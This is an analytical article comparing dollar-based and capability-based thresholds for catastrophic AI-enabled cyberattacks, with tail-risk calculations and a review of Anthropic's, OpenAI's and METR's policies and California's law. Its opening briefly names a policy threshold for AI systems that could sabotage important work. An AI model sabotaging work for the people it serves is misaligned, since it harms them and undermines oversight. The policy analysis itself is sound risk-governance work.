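The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no capability threshold for cyberattacks and no dollar amount. Its four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the automation of research. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves California's definition to a separate document. That document covers cyberattacks and, according to Anthropic, uses tiers of model capability.

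Under the policy, Anthropic may also use the risk that other developers' models already pose as a baseline, and argue that its own models add little to it when that risk is high. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This requirement makes the choice of baseline more visible, but it doesn't limit the added damage.

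*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers, including Google DeepMind. Google's policy uses "critical capability levels", so it also starts from a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison with existing tools sets a baseline but not an acceptable loss.

A capability threshold can be much more precise than OpenAI's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version), a template for companies to adapt, includes a tier for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours.

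An outside evaluator with suitable problems could check this in days. But the template doesn't connect eight hours with any amount of damage. A limit of four or 16 hours would be just as easy to test, and choosing among these limits requires an estimate of the harm a model could do at each level.

### How often a $1 billion attack happens

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would leave the probability of a $1 billion attack very uncertain. That probability depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as losses increase. Suppose there are 100 cyber incidents a year that cost more than $10 million each, and that their losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy tails. Then

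expected number above $1 billion = 100 × ($10 million / $1 billion)^a

The tail exponent, a, measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, losses above any given amount are ten times as common as losses above ten times that amount. If a is 1.5, they are about 32 times as common, and if it is 0.7, only about five times.

If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one incident above $1 billion in a year (the exceedance probability) is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number of such incidents per year. The table compares this probability without AI to the probability if AI makes incidents of every size 30% more frequent.

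| Tail exponent | Expected number above $1 billion, without AI | With AI | Exceedance probability, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 63% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5.2 | 98% | 99% |

Changing the exponent from 1.5 to 0.7 raises the expected number of incidents 40-fold, while AI raises it by 30%. Uncertainty about the baseline also makes the added damage uncertain. AI adds 0.03 incidents a year in the first row and 1.2 in the last, a 40-fold difference, even though it has the same effect on attackers in both.

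The exponent also affects how much more often incidents exceed OpenAI's lower amount than its higher one. If it is 1, incidents above $1 billion are 200 times as common as incidents above $200 billion, and if it is 1.5, they are about 2,800 times as common. A company that confirmed the larger losses were rare enough would therefore learn very little about how common the smaller ones are.

The expected annual loss has the same problem. If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average loss unless losses are capped. With a cap of $150 billion per incident, the 100 incidents would cost a total of about $3 billion a year if the exponent is 1.5, $10 billion if it is 1, and $40 billion if it is 0.7.

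Better records would reduce the uncertainty only slowly, because the standard error of an exponent a estimated from n incidents is about a/√n. With complete loss figures for 100 incidents and a true exponent of 1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. The expected number of incidents above $1 billion could then be from 0.4 to 2.5 a year. With reliable figures for only 20 of the incidents, the range would be about 0.13 to 7.5, which is wider than the range in the table.

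Researchers could instead count the largest attacks. At least four attacks between 2017 and 2025 plausibly cost $1 billion or more: WannaCry, NotPetya, the Bybit theft and the Jaguar Land Rover attack. If there were no others, the true rate of such attacks could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 a year.

AI could also change the exponent. If it helps attackers reach larger or better connected victims, large incidents become more common relative to small ones. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.9 would raise the expected number of incidents above $1 billion from 1 to about 1.6, even if the total stayed at 100. This increase of about 60% is about twice the 30% rise in frequency, but a trial that measures only how often attackers succeed would not detect it.

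If a model gives attackers nothing beyond the AI they already have, its added damage relative to that AI is zero, whatever the exponent or the baseline loss. A company can therefore be fairly confident that a weak model is below a dollar threshold, if the threshold counts only damage beyond what available AI already makes possible. The estimate becomes unreliable for models that clearly improve on available AI, which are the ones regulators most need to assess.

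### What a testable threshold would specify

A dollar amount becomes testable only when the rule also defines the comparison, the costs, the period, the acceptable probability and the required confidence. California's definition leaves most of these open:

| Element | California's law | Invented example of a testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Excludes information available elsewhere, but otherwise unspecified | The AI that attackers can already use |
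| Cost types | Damage to or loss of tangible or intangible property, excluding equity | Stolen money, repairs, and profits lost by victims and their customers |
| Period | None | 12 months after release |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | The model may add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of an incident above $1 billion |
| Margin | None | The developer must be 90% confident that the model meets the limit |

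The rule would also have to define an incident. If criminals use the same software flaw against 1,000 companies in a month, the losses could count as one incident or 1,000. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have handled this case better than the enacted wording.

If a rule limits the percentage-point rise in the chance of a large incident, the same model can pass or fail depending on the tail exponent. Suppose a model makes incidents of every size 5% more frequent. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the chance of at least one incident above $1 billion in a year rises by about 0.5 percentage points, so the model passes the example rule. With an exponent of 1, the chance rises by 1.8 points and the model fails.

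With an exponent of 0.7, the model adds more large incidents than in either of the other cases, but it passes again because the chance of at least one rises by only 0.3 percentage points. That chance was already close to 100%, so it could not rise much. If $1 billion incidents happen nearly every year, a limit on their expected number would work better than a limit on the chance of at least one.

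The margin a rule allows for uncertainty can matter as much as its dollar limit. In SaferAI's risk model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the most likely yearly loss with the AI of late 2025 was $103 million and the 95th percentile was $1.7 billion. Under a limit of $1 billion a year, the AI would pass if judged by the most likely loss but fail if judged by the 95th percentile. A strict margin would block models because the estimates are poor, while a rule based on the most likely loss would ignore a substantial chance of much larger losses.

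Other industries do set limits in this form. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses AI companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. In finance, for example, EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive losses so large that they have only a one-in-200 chance of occurring in a given year.

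Insurers can estimate many risks from decades of claims, but there are almost no loss data for cyberattacks that use the newest AI models. By the time researchers had analysed any records of such attacks, the records would describe older models. A dollar threshold would still require companies to state their assumptions so that outsiders could challenge them, but it would not make the resulting estimates accurate.

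### Dollar thresholds and capability thresholds

A dollar threshold measures the harm that legislators want to prevent, so it can cover dangers that a list of technical abilities would miss. GovAI estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime, much of it to fraud. If a model raised those losses by 1% because it wrote more convincing messages, it would add $2 billion a year without finding any software flaws. OpenAI's top tier wouldn't cover that harm, and neither would a limit on single incidents, so the threshold would have to apply to the yearly total.

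Dollar estimates can also account for changing circumstances. An ability that could cause great damage in 2026 may add little in 2028 if defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits or if attackers can download an equally capable model. A capability threshold gives the same result in both years unless someone revises it. Dollar estimates also let evaluators compare the harm from a release with its benefits, including losses the model could help defenders prevent.

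These advantages depend on having a usable estimate. When the evidence allows a 40-fold range, a developer that wants to release a model can choose reasonable assumptions that put the estimate below the threshold, and a critic can choose equally reasonable ones that put it above. The developer also has most of the information about the model. A dollar threshold would therefore be a weak basis for deciding on a single release, at least until there are much better loss data.

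Capability thresholds are far better suited than dollar thresholds to deciding whether to release a model. Evaluators can test them before anyone is harmed, governments can repeat the tests, and a company can act on the result within days, as OpenAI did with Astra. A company can also be cautious without calculating a probability, by treating a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out.

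But vague wording can make a capability threshold almost as hard to apply as a dollar one. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires exploits for "many" critical systems that are "hardened", and evaluators could disagree about what both words mean. Precise thresholds based on benchmarks avoid this problem, but once a model scores 100% on a benchmark such as ExploitBench, that benchmark can't show whether the model's successor is more dangerous.

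A capability threshold also depends on an unstated estimate of damage, because someone had to decide that a certain level of ability was dangerous and a slightly lower level was not. Careful testing won't reveal whether that decision was wrong.

### Triggers after release

A trigger after release responds to harm that has already happened. California's law requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering the incident, and Illinois's law will generally allow 72 hours. A regulator could go further and require stronger safeguards or restrict access after such a report. The regulator would not have to forecast the effects of a release, but investigators would still have to establish that the model contributed to the loss.

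A $1 billion trigger would work slowly. The Cyber Monitoring Centre published its estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack about seven weeks after production stopped, and even then the total depended on how quickly the company recovered. A developer might not know within 15 days whether an attack had caused more than $1 billion in damage. The trigger would also come too late for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

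Attacks of this size are also too rare to reveal a trend. In the example with a tail exponent of 1, AI raises the number of incidents above $1 billion from 1 to 1.3 a year. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 200 years of records from before the release and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. For incidents above $10 million, which rise from 100 to 130 a year, they would need about two years of records from before and two from after.

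Regulators would therefore learn much more from requiring reports of AI-assisted attacks that cost $10 million than from waiting for one that costs $1 billion. Two years is still long compared with the time between new AI models, so the reports would be more useful for correcting risk models and thresholds than for judging any one release.

The three approaches can complement one another. Legislators can choose a dollar amount, researchers can estimate which abilities could plausibly cause losses of that size, and companies can test for those abilities before releasing a model. Records of smaller attacks can then show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

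California's law already requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specifically require them to show how they got from $1 billion to a particular capability. Publishing that reasoning would take them little work. If it were required, OpenAI would have to explain why almost the same description of a dangerous model fits both $1 billion and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
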